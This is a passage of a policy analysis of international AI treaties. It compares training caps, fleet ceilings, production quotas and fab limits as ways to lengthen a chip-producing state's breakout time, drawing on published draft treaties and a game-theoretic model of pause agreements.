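# Capping AI chip production or capping training: the choice for states with their own chip plants

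## What a compute cap limits, and why domestic chip plants matter

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would impose a training cap, which limits how much computation anyone may use to build a new AI model but leaves people free to run existing ones. Supporters hope a cap would hold back dangerous systems without giving up useful ones. Computation is a practical target because training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories, so inspectors have something physical to look for. But the chips that run existing models can also be used for training that exceeds the cap, so a state that manufactures its own can comply for years while steadily becoming more able to break the cap.

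Suppose that a state joins a treaty with a training cap. On that day its data centres hold 200,000 AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Its own plants make another 200,000 every year, and all of them go to permitted uses such as answering questions and writing software. Inspectors come for four years and find nothing wrong, because nothing is wrong. Then the government announces that it is leaving. It now owns a million accelerators, five times its original number, and its plants are still turning out more. (The figures are invented, for ease of arithmetic.)

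Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for a state leaving or violating an agreement and racing to the prohibited capability before others can respond. The state's breakout reserve is the permitted chips and plants that it could turn to prohibited training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, think it would be "especially concerning" if a country joined, built up an AI chip supply chain and then withdrew. The economist Gan (2026) describes the general mechanism in *Agreements Have a Clock*: computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone honours, so a state that later breaks the pause needs less time to reach the point where the frontier stopped.

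### Training, inference and how to count them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that creates those numbers or substantially changes them. The broad definition in Scher and colleagues' draft covers the first long run on a mass of data, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program adjusts it according to the results. Inference is running an existing model, for example to answer a question, without changing its numbers.

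Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Scher and colleagues use that rate to define the H100-equivalent, a unit for comparing different accelerators. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged Nvidia's H200 some 30 percent more powerful than the best Chinese chip of the time, Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H200 has different memory from the H100 but does arithmetic at the same rate, so a thousand 910Cs would count for something like 770 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and networking, which also matter in training, though Scher and colleagues think they matter less than speed.

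A training run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, the size above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. On the same assumptions, the state in the example would need 58 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with its original chips, and less than 12 days with its million chips. Real clusters of that size lose some efficiency, but a cap stated in FLOP does not limit how fast the chips' owner could exceed it.

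At present, chips can move very freely between training and inference. Gan treats customer service, capability research and safety research as drawing on one pool of chips, so each use takes from the others. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, likewise divides a nation's total computing power between training and inference. It estimates that training recently took nearly 70 percent of AI data-centre capacity, and that a shift towards inference is likely over the next five to ten years. If that is right, a treaty that exempts inference would cover a shrinking share of every chip fleet.

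The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that used one standard type of Nvidia rack for both training and core inference. The reinforcement-learning phase ran on about 10,500 chips for some four weeks, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips producing the model's attempts for every chip updating the model. Only a sixth to a fifth of the machines were therefore training in the narrow sense of updating the model at any moment. The developer changed this split as convenient, resizing the training part five ways without losing its progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also describe today's AI hardware as fairly general-purpose. They allow that chips may become much more specialised in future, which would help a training cap a good deal but has not happened yet.

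### From wafer to server rack

An accelerator contains parts from several kinds of plant, and a limit on production has to apply to one or more of those kinds of plant.

The processor itself, called the logic die, is made on a silicon wafer, a thin disc about 30 centimetres across. In a fab, or chip plant, machines deposit, pattern and etch one layer after another on the wafer over several months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Some dies always fail. The share that works is called the yield, and a fab's output of working dies depends on it as much as on the number of wafers started.

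Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. In the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs for most leading accelerators, the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that wires them together, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains. After the packages are tested, other factories mount them on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, with networking, power and cooling.

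The scarcest step sets the output of the whole chain. From late 2024 to early 2025 that step was packaging. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's supply of both HBM and TSMC's type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Most advanced logic wafers go into phones, computers and other products. A state with enough memory and packaging could switch logic lines from phone processors to accelerators without building a new fab, so anyone drafting a limit would learn little about how many accelerators the state could make by counting logic fabs alone.

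### Four things to limit

An agreement can limit training runs, the stock of chips, the yearly supply of new chips, or the capacity to make them. These limits would have very different effects on the state with 200,000 accelerators and plants that make 200,000 a year. For example, if the agreement limited only training runs, the state could still double its stock in a year.

With a training cap alone, the state still reaches a million accelerators in four years and may build as many plants as it can afford.

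Now replace the cap with a fleet ceiling, a limit on the total accelerators a state may hold, whatever their use or origin. Set at 200,000, the ceiling stops the growth. It does not stop the state from training a model of any size on the chips it has. Nor does it idle the plants, which can go on working if the state exports or scraps an old chip for every new one, and on leaving the treaty it can simply stop scrapping. (If the ceiling counts chips and not H100-equivalents, each replacement can also be faster than the chip it replaces.)

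A production quota limits how many accelerators, or how much computing power, a state may make in a year. Under a quota of 50,000 accelerators a year, the fleet would still double to 400,000 in four years, and imports would add to that unless the treaty covered them too. Three quarters of the plant capacity would sit idle but ready for use. If the treaty instead froze the plants at their present capacity, by forbidding new fabs and new lithography machines, the state could not speed up production after withdrawing, but it would still reach its million chips on schedule.

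Scher and colleagues' draft treats sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of chips, because accelerators typically last only a few years, whereas a plant can supply new ones for many years. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three of the same researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), describe a moratorium on making new AI chips as a plan in its own right, since the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They think that also controlling existing chips would help but might not be necessary.

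A fab-level declaration is a plant operator's report on the plant's equipment, wafer starts, yields and output, and it is open to inspection. It does not limit anything by itself, but is meant to show other states whether a quota is being obeyed or, if there is no quota, how large a reserve is building up.

A training cap is still useful because it is the only one of the four limits that acts directly on the dangerous activity, and it does so from the first day. The other three protect against what happens if the treaty ends.

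### States that buy chips and states that make them

For a state that imports all its accelerators, the supplying countries can set a fleet ceiling without writing one into any treaty. They decide how many chips to sell. If the buyer withdraws they stop selling, and it must make do with a fleet that ages and does not grow. (It does keep that fleet: Harack and colleagues point out that a state leaving an agreement might seize whatever hardware stands on its territory.)

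The United States once tried to manage most of the world's access to advanced chips in roughly this way. Its AI diffusion rule governed who could import the chips and how many, where buyers could install them, and under what security conditions, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The United States has since dropped the rule, and some chips get past supply controls anyway. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, from the law firm Steptoe, cites a 2023 estimate that smugglers could bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, and adds that the true number may be far higher. Even several times that number would be far fewer than a working fab and packaging line can supply.

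Other governments lose most of their leverage over a state with its own chip plants. If they refuse to sell it chips, it can make replacements, and refusing to sell it chipmaking machines slows its expansion but leaves its existing production lines in place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart consider shared export controls among treaty members and find it hard to make them robust to a country that later decides to break the agreement. To do more, outsiders would have to persuade the government, punish it or physically attack the plants.

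Hardly any state is purely one or the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the supply chain is. In Taiwan, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States are the only makers of HBM, and Samsung also makes advanced logic. The United States has Nvidia, which designs most of the world's accelerators, and advanced logic fabs run by Intel and by TSMC in Arizona. It still relies heavily on Taiwan for finished accelerators and on ASML for lithography, and, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), on Chinese manufacturing for key data-centre components. The Netherlands and Japan make few accelerators or none, but they supply indispensable machines, which gives them influence over the size of other states' accelerator fleets even though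 their own are small.

China is the most important case here, and its chip industry is only partly independent. Huawei designs accelerators, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, fabricates advanced logic. But Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how much they depended on foreign companies. ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing machines that SMIC relied on, Chinese buyers were able to stockpile HBM, and Huawei obtained logic dies from TSMC through two little-known Chinese design firms acting as proxies. China also buys finished accelerators. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that when Washington loosened its export rules in January 2026, the computing power newly available to Chinese buyers was roughly twice what Chinese fabs could produce.

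A cut-off would therefore hurt China. The loss of imported chips would be felt at once, but the effect on China's own plants would be slow, because machines keep running for a while after their maker pulls out its engineers, and a stockpile of memory can cover the gap in supply. A cut-off that takes several years to have a serious effect is of little use to a treaty partner worried about the first year after a withdrawal from the treaty. The effect would also weaken with each type of equipment or memory that China learns to make at home.

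### Cheating in secret and leaving in the open

Most of the technical work on AI treaties concerns secret violations, such as a hidden data centre, chips diverted between factory and customer, or a forbidden training run disguised as ordinary service. Koopmanschap and Barten divide detection into three tasks: checking that monitored chips do no forbidden work, ensuring that all newly made chips enter monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. Even if inspectors did all three perfectly, the state in the opening example would pass every check, because its million accelerators would all be declared, monitored and busy with permitted work until the hour it withdrew. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly end their analysis at detection and leave aside what the response should be.

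Scher and colleagues likewise concede that their draft's methods for finding covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". For those they rely on nonproliferation and enforcement. But their nonproliferation measures begin with export controls and aim mainly at states outside the agreement, so stopping a former member with working fabs would depend mainly on enforcement, which runs from diplomacy and sanctions up to disrupting the project by other means. The commentator Friedman argues more broadly, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that monitoring can help to establish that a state has broken an obligation but cannot give that state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

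Inspection is still useful when a state leaves the agreement openly. The other parties know the size and location of its chip fleet on the day it leaves, and they may notice preparations, such as new networking between data centres that had served only inference. A careful government would hide what preparations it could, so a breakout can combine secret preparation with open withdrawal.

An agreement could include a way to disable a state's chips if it withdraws. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that stops working once somebody removes it from its expected configuration, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for remote deactivation. If the locks hold, this could work well against a state that imports its chips, but a state that produces them can make its next batch without locks. Its existing fleet might stop working the day it withdraws, but its fabs would still work. Its breakout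 time, which runs from the decision to break out until the state reaches the prohibited capability, would then depend on how fast those fabs could build a new fleet.

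## What published treaty drafts would cap

To slow that rebuilding, a treaty would have to cover chip plants as well as training runs. Published designs differ on whether it should. The fullest draft, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), caps training and holds a limit on chip production in reserve. A proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" includes production quotas among its main tools. Plan A, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, lets computing power grow and relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's computing power.

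Researchers and campaigners wrote all three drafts, and none came from negotiations between governments. The drafts are good evidence of which designs are available and why someone might prefer one to another, but not of whether those designs would work or whether Washington and Beijing would sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling many of their numbers guesses and writing that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

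### Training runs and declared clusters

The MIRI draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance, open its code and data to the treaty's technical staff, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. A tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many of them are already public and cannot be recalled.

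These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limits low to leave a margin, because better methods keep reducing the compute that training needs. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research into training methods. It also restricts research into more powerful AI chips and better ways of fabricating them. If those restrictions held, a state replacing its old accelerators could not go beyond the best designs that existed when the treaty began. China's chips trail Nvidia's, so China might still be able to catch up if the treaty's staff did not count imitation as research.

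Article V gives each party 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. The party must hand over a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, which makes it harder to build a secret reserve from chips reported as scrapped.

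Article V lets a party own any number of chips, provided that it does not spread them over more sites than inspectors can cover. One reason given for concentrating chips is the risk of breakout, when a government leaves the treaty. Chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. That helps only while the operator obeys the treaty, and in a breakout the operator answers to the government that is leaving.

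Article VII requires continuous checks on how the declared chips are used, by methods ranging from resident inspectors to devices on the chips. If the checks cannot distinguish permitted from prohibited work, the owner must switch the chips off.

The authors would allow existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they thought these models were not obviously capable enough for inference to bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that a treaty would have to control inference too once a model can do much of the work of AI research. A large permitted fleet of chips could then be dangerous even without a prohibited training run, so the case for limiting the number of chips would no longer depend only on the risk of breakout.

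### The optional production limit

Article VI covers new chips. Monitoring starts when plants fabricate the logic dies and HBM, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished accelerators are installed in a declared cluster. A plant that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips until they can track it. For plants they can track, only the article's seventh and last paragraph addresses the volume of output.

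Paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, to "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips" to keep parties from accumulating excess production capacity that could make a rapid breakout possible. The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that would shorten the time a party needs to develop superintelligence after it withdraws. Scher and colleagues therefore saw that a training cap is weak on its own and added a production cap to address this, but they made it optional and left it to a body that may find it hard to use.

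The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and it can take new measures only by consensus. Either government could therefore block a production limit, and the one whose plants are growing faster would have more reason to. If the treaty itself contained a quota, production would stay capped until both governments agreed to raise it.

Paragraph 7 also contains no figure and does not divide the total among the parties. The division would probably be the hardest thing to negotiate. Under a single worldwide total, China could take a growing share while plants in Taiwan cut back.

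The allowance for replacement could also be generous. If the state with 200,000 accelerators expects each one to last four years, it needs 50,000 new chips a year to replace them. Its fleet stays at 200,000 if it destroys an old chip for every new one, but doubles in four years if the old chips still work and the state keeps them. Article V provides for tracking retired chips until they are destroyed, but it does not require anyone to retire a chip. A production limit would therefore need a matching rule on scrapping to prevent stockpiling, and the two together would amount to a fleet ceiling.

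Like any quota, the limit would leave idle production lines that a state could use after withdrawing. The draft's rules on chipmaking equipment do more to restrain capacity itself. Because plants outlast the chips they make, the draft is stricter about equipment sales than chip sales. It presumes approval for chip sales within and between parties, but each sale of equipment for making AI chips needs consensus in the Executive Council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the agreement.

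The equipment rule covers transfers within a party as well as between parties. Read literally, it would require American consent before a Chinese toolmaker could sell SMIC an etching machine for an AI chip line. Intel would likewise need Chinese consent for new machines on such a line in the United States. The rule would limit China's future capacity more directly than any other clause in the draft, and Beijing seems very unlikely to accept it as written.

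The rule also has a large gap, because paragraph 6 lets parties trade equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, and much the same lithography and etching machines make both. A state could add production lines for phone processors without seeking approval, then convert them to AI chips after leaving the treaty. It would still need enough HBM and advanced packaging for the extra dies. Accelerators use most of the world's supply of both, so a treaty could limit them with less disruption to the rest of the chip industry.

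### The case for and against a total production ban

A complete ban on AI chips would protect better against an open breakout than anything in the draft, as its authors largely concede. They write that if the world decommissioned both its existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Building a chip industry is slow and conspicuous, so other states would have time to intervene. The estimate assumes that algorithms do not improve much in the meantime, since a better algorithm would let the country manage with fewer chips.

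That decade depends on destroying existing chips. A ban on new production alone would leave the state in the example with its 200,000 accelerators, and on the day of signing it could break out as fast as under a training cap. The protection would build up gradually as the old chips wore out.

Scher and colleagues would nonetheless let production continue. They think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so they do not find the longer breakout time under a ban "clearly worth the cost" of losing the benefits of AI chips in permitted uses. A ban would also still require inspectors to confirm that the plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. The right to make and own AI chips under supervision is also one of the draft's incentives to join, since states outside would face an embargo. Scher and colleagues would consider a ban if it proved impossible to monitor production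 and prevent smuggling.

They also address the objection that existing chips make breakout too fast. They are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce the agreement, should be enough to stop rogue states from building superintelligence even where AI infrastructure exists. They add that their balance between cost and protection may not be the best.

The reply is weakest if the state that leaves is China. Verification would reveal a breakout to other governments, but an open withdrawal would do that anyway. Enforcement would mean sanctions, sabotage or worse against a nuclear-armed state that helped found the treaty and makes its own chips. The reply also gives no estimate of how long a breakout from existing infrastructure would take, which is needed to judge whether enforcement could work in time. Views at MIRI differ on how much to stop, since Barnett and two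 of his co-authors on this draft had earlier described a moratorium on new chips as a plan in its own right.

A ban could make secret cheating more rewarding. If a government hid 100,000 accelerators before production stopped, they would give it little advantage over lawful developers who were still advancing with millions of chips. But if everyone else had given up AI chips and lawful research had stopped, the government could in time get far ahead. Whether a ban makes the world safer overall therefore depends partly on how many chips a state could hide at the outset and how much progress a small secret project could make with them over ten or twenty years.

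Koopmanschap and Barten think halting production is technically feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and suppliers of EUV machines. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are most of the difficulty for a state with its own plants, since nobody outside China can order SMIC to stop production.

### Quotas in the Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives production quotas a much larger role. It proposes a Compute Pause Button, a set of controls that would together prevent any training run above a chosen size. The paper does not set that size, but it mentions 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit, as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. Some controls are built into the chips, some track chips and components, and some legally restrict who may make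 and export them.

Under the production quotas, governments would first agree which chips count as high-performance, using measures such as computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on standard tests. Each country or bloc would then allot quotas to its own manufacturers, and an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers would coordinate the totals. A company would need a licence to produce above a set volume. Plants would log every batch of wafers, and inspectors would compare the log with factory output and shipping records. A company that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence, or be put on a blacklist that cuts it off from lithography machines and design software.

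Al Ramiah and colleagues base their proposal partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to the legitimate need it expects. Under a training cap, the legitimate need for accelerators would be mainly for inference, and demand for inference may grow for a long time. If that demand doubled every year, a regulator following the drug agency's principle would let production double too, and the breakout reserve would grow just as fast. The proposal does allow governments to adjust quotas in response to stockpiles and political tension, so a regulator could tighten them as fleets grew, but it gives no figure for the cap and leaves open how far to tighten them.

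Their reasons for quotas also differ from the MIRI draft's. They want to slow the growth of frontier AI, reduce the hardware available for unmonitored training, and give regulators time to put safety tests in place. These reasons would hold even if no state ever left the agreement. A quota designed to set the pace of AI development might also limit a breakout reserve, but a pace that regulators find comfortable could still allow a large one.

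China is not named among the examples of who would set the quotas (the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) or among the chip-producing countries that might agree on the technical definitions. These are only examples, and the proposal may well be meant to include China. If China did not take part, the quotas would reduce the supply of chips for everybody else while Chinese plants kept running, and China's share of the world's computing power would rise. The threat of blacklisting would also weaken as Chinese suppliers learned to make the machines and software themselves.

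Another part of the proposal, "offline licensing", could limit the use of chips that a state already has. Each chip would perform a set number of operations and then need a new licence from a national regulator or treaty body. A state that withdrew from the treaty could use up its current licences but would get no more. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that chipmakers could introduce a version through firmware, the basic software built into a chip, within about a year. But they rate that version's resistance to tampering as low, and a government with its own chip designers would be among the most likely to defeat it. A version built into the hardware would be harder to defeat but would take longer to develop.

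### Growth and deterrence in Plan A

In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends a scenario called Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two powers deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

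A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), describes a regime built on control of the chip supply and monitored data centres. According to the summary, the system would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited "whitesites". Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the percentage applied to that stock, about 300,000 chips would escape tracking. The summary also mentions an assumption that untrackable computing power will become feasible in about ten years.

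Plan A would let the world's fleet of AI chips grow. In the early 2030s AI grows rapidly. In the middle of the decade developers pause, with models at the level of human geniuses, to work on making them safe, and later they put millions of such systems to work. Through much of this, regulators try to get most progress from larger training runs and to hold back improvements in algorithms, partly because governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. Larger runs and millions of working systems need more chips, so fleets would be far larger at the end of the plan than at the beginning, and a state that left late would have a great deal of computing power.

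The proposed answer to that danger is deterrence. Each side's newest computers stand where the other side can reach them, so a government that broke the deal could expect to lose the machines it hoped to exploit. This addresses open withdrawal more directly than the MIRI draft, which relies on enforcement in general. But it is limited when the government has its own chip plants, because destroying a data centre does not destroy the fab that supplied it. To keep the state from rebuilding, the other side would have to attack fabs on that state's territory or be ready to strike the new data centres. Each government would have to believe that the other would do this and that the war would stop there.

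In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader suggested a variant called "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of computing power instead of building large numbers of data centres, but let algorithms keep improving. The reader guessed that in many circumstances this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would leave a state with a much smaller breakout reserve, but better algorithms would reduce the number of chips that a breakout requires.

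Another reader took Plan A to assume that the slowdown would eventually collapse and the race would resume. On that reading, Plan A accepts a large fleet at the time of the collapse in exchange for several more years of safety research. One co-author seemed unsure that this was the right trade, writing in the same discussion that Plan S, the group's sketch of a much longer halt, "might even be better than Plan A".

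### Two proposals out of eight

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Only two, the MIRI draft and the Compute Pause Button, include caps on chip production.

The other six all rely on a registry of chip locations. Miotti and colleagues combine it with reports on how owners use their computing power. Aguirre's proposal and the one by Baker and colleagues include both measures and also track production. Harack and colleagues pair the registry with production tracking and fab inspections. Wasil and colleagues add fab inspections, a search for illegal trade and the use of financial intelligence. The earlier study by Scher and Thiergart has the longest list of measures and is the only one of the six to include export controls on AI chips. These measures would let other governments see a state's stock of chips growing, but would give them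 no agreed right to stop it.

Only two of the eight papers include quotas, but four of the other six (those by Harack, Wasil, Baker, and Scher and Thiergart) are mainly about how to verify whatever limits states choose, so their omission of quotas is not a rejection. The eight are also not fully independent, because Scher worked on three of them and Koopmanschap is an author of both the comparison and the Pause Button paper. The categories are rough too. The optional power in the MIRI draft gets the same mark as the central quotas of the Pause Button, and the Pause Button gets no mark for fab inspections, though Al Ramiah and colleagues call for them.

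More surprisingly, the comparison has no category for a cap on the size of a state's accelerator fleet. The proposals offer many ways to count a state's accelerators and monitor their use, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals focus mostly on keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules. Neither of the two production caps includes a number. To choose a number, negotiators would need to know how much faster a state could break out with each addition to its fleet.

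## Models and arithmetic: how a permitted fleet shortens breakout time

A first estimate needs only a short formula. It adds the time a state takes to prepare its chips for a large training run to the time the run itself takes:

*Breakout time = conversion delay + training FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)*

The conversion delay is the time needed to turn data centres that serve users into a training cluster. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100 percent because chips in a large cluster often wait for data or for each other.

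The training FLOP in the formula is the amount the prohibited capability requires, which may be far above the treaty's cap. With a million H100-equivalents, a state would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes, but 10²⁴ FLOP is less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows how large a training run a really dangerous model would need, so the formula is worth running with several sizes.

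### A worked example

All the inputs here are illustrative. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the H100's 16-bit speed, and utilisation is 40 percent. A million chips then perform 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. They would finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, while 3 million chips would take about 10 days.

Suppose a state has a million chips when a treaty begins and withdraws four years later. Chips last four years, so 250,000 wear out each year.

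- Under a training cap alone, the state's plants make 750,000 chips a year. The fleet grows by 500,000 a year and reaches 3 million.
- Under a fleet ceiling of 1 million, the same plants can keep running, but the fleet stays at 1 million.
- Under a production quota of 250,000 a year, new chips only replace worn-out ones, so the fleet stays at 1 million, provided that the state scraps the old ones.

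| Limit | Fleet at withdrawal | 10²⁷ FLOP, no delay | 10²⁷ FLOP, 60-day delay | 10²⁸ FLOP, 60-day delay | 10²⁸ FLOP, 60-day delay, new chips join the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap alone | 3 million | 10 days | 70 days | 156 days | 150 days |
| Ceiling of 1 million | 1 million | 29 days | 89 days | 349 days | 275 days |
| Quota of 250,000 a year | 1 million | 29 days | 89 days | 349 days | 316 days |

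Without a conversion delay, tripling the fleet cuts breakout time by two-thirds. Most of that reduction comes from the earlier additions to the fleet, since the first 500,000 extra chips shorten the 10²⁷ FLOP run by nearly 10 days and the last 500,000 by only two.

Extra chips shorten the training run but not the conversion delay. With a 60-day delay, tripling the fleet saves 19 days out of 89 at 10²⁷ FLOP, about a fifth, and 193 days out of 349 at 10²⁸ FLOP, more than half. A fleet ceiling is therefore much more useful against a long run than a short one. With a million chips, the run takes as long as the delay at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For runs well below that size, a treaty would gain more by slowing conversion than by limiting the number of chips.

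The last column of the table adds the chips that the plants make during the run. Under the ceiling, plants that make 750,000 chips a year would cut the breakout time for a 10²⁸ FLOP run from 349 days to 275. If the quota had kept the plants small, at 250,000 chips a year, the time would fall only to 316 days. If the quota had instead left larger plants partly idle, and they restarted at once, the time would also fall to 275 days. For the 10²⁷ FLOP run, new chips would save only about four days, because few would arrive in time.

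This arithmetic leaves out research. It assumes that the state already knows how to build the prohibited model, makes no failed attempts, and needs only one big computation. A state starting from behind would also need chips to run experiments.

### Gan's agreement clock

Gan models breakout as a research programme with two players, a leader and a follower. Any two parties could fill these roles, but the main application is Plan A's pause between the United States and China. Capability runs from 0, an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Installed compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress, so research capacity doubles once a year.

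The follower begins six months behind the leader and has two sources of progress. One is its own research, which speeds up as its compute and models improve. The other is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, which closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

Now suppose that both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. Its catch-up time is the number of months it needs to reach the point where the leader stopped. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

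*T = ln(1 + u) / δ*

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. That is why a follower only six months behind takes 12 months to catch up.

A follower that breaks the pause on its first day takes those 12 months to do the missing research. After a year of full compliance it would take 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, because its compute keeps growing during the pause. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this change, since both countries have stopped improving their models and the gap between them stays the same.

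The leader has to discover the breach and react within the catch-up time. Gan subtracts a restart delay, the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, and calls the remainder the response window. Gan then uses a game between the two governments to determine whether the window is long enough. Each government does better if both pause than if both race, but does best by advancing while the other pauses. Inspectors find a secret programme at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the governments spend more on monitoring. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the window is shorter, but neither government will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

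With Gan's numbers, those two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but the governments would refuse to pay for the monitoring. The standard of deterrence is also fairly weak, because the least monitoring that deters cheating gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time.

The agreement's end date depends most on compute growth and the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. The main case assumes no restart delay. A one-month delay brings the end date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. Doubling the leader's 18-month climb hardly changes the date.

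These dates are not forecasts, because the 18 months, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also writes that no evidence guides the values the governments place on survival and on control. The result also depends on what counts as winning. In one run of the model, the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause. The follower passes the frozen frontier, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower's research moves at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. Breakout time therefore matters only if a temporary lead is worth having, for example because a government could use it before the other caught up.

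### What a ceiling would do to the clock

Gan assumes that compute keeps growing and does not model a treaty that stops it. But the equations can be applied to such a treaty, because the date of a breakout affects the catch-up time only through the compute accumulated by then. If a ceiling held the follower's fleet at its first-day size until the follower broke out, and growth then resumed at the old rate, catching up would take 12 months whether the breakout came in the first year or the fifth.

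The value of that depends on how fast the fleet would have grown without the ceiling. Gan assumes a sixteenfold increase in two years, which roughly halves the catch-up time. The fleet in the worked example only triples in four years. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it would rise by a factor of 1.7 over those four years. Gan's follower gains that much in under 10 months. If growth after the breakout followed Gan's rate, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to a little over nine. For China, the ceiling's value therefore depends heavily on how many chips its plants can actually make.

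An open withdrawal is simpler than a secret one, because the leader learns of it at once and needs only to restart before the follower catches up. Even after a two-year pause, the leader would have more than five months to do so. But in Gan's model the leader responds only by rejoining the race, which may protect its position but does not stop dangerous AI.

The threat to restart may also be hard to believe when it comes from a government that joined the treaty because it feared a race. In the game's main version, a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and mutual restraint 10 percent. With the hazards from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Racing becomes survivable enough for the threat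 to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

### If the rival's fleet grows too

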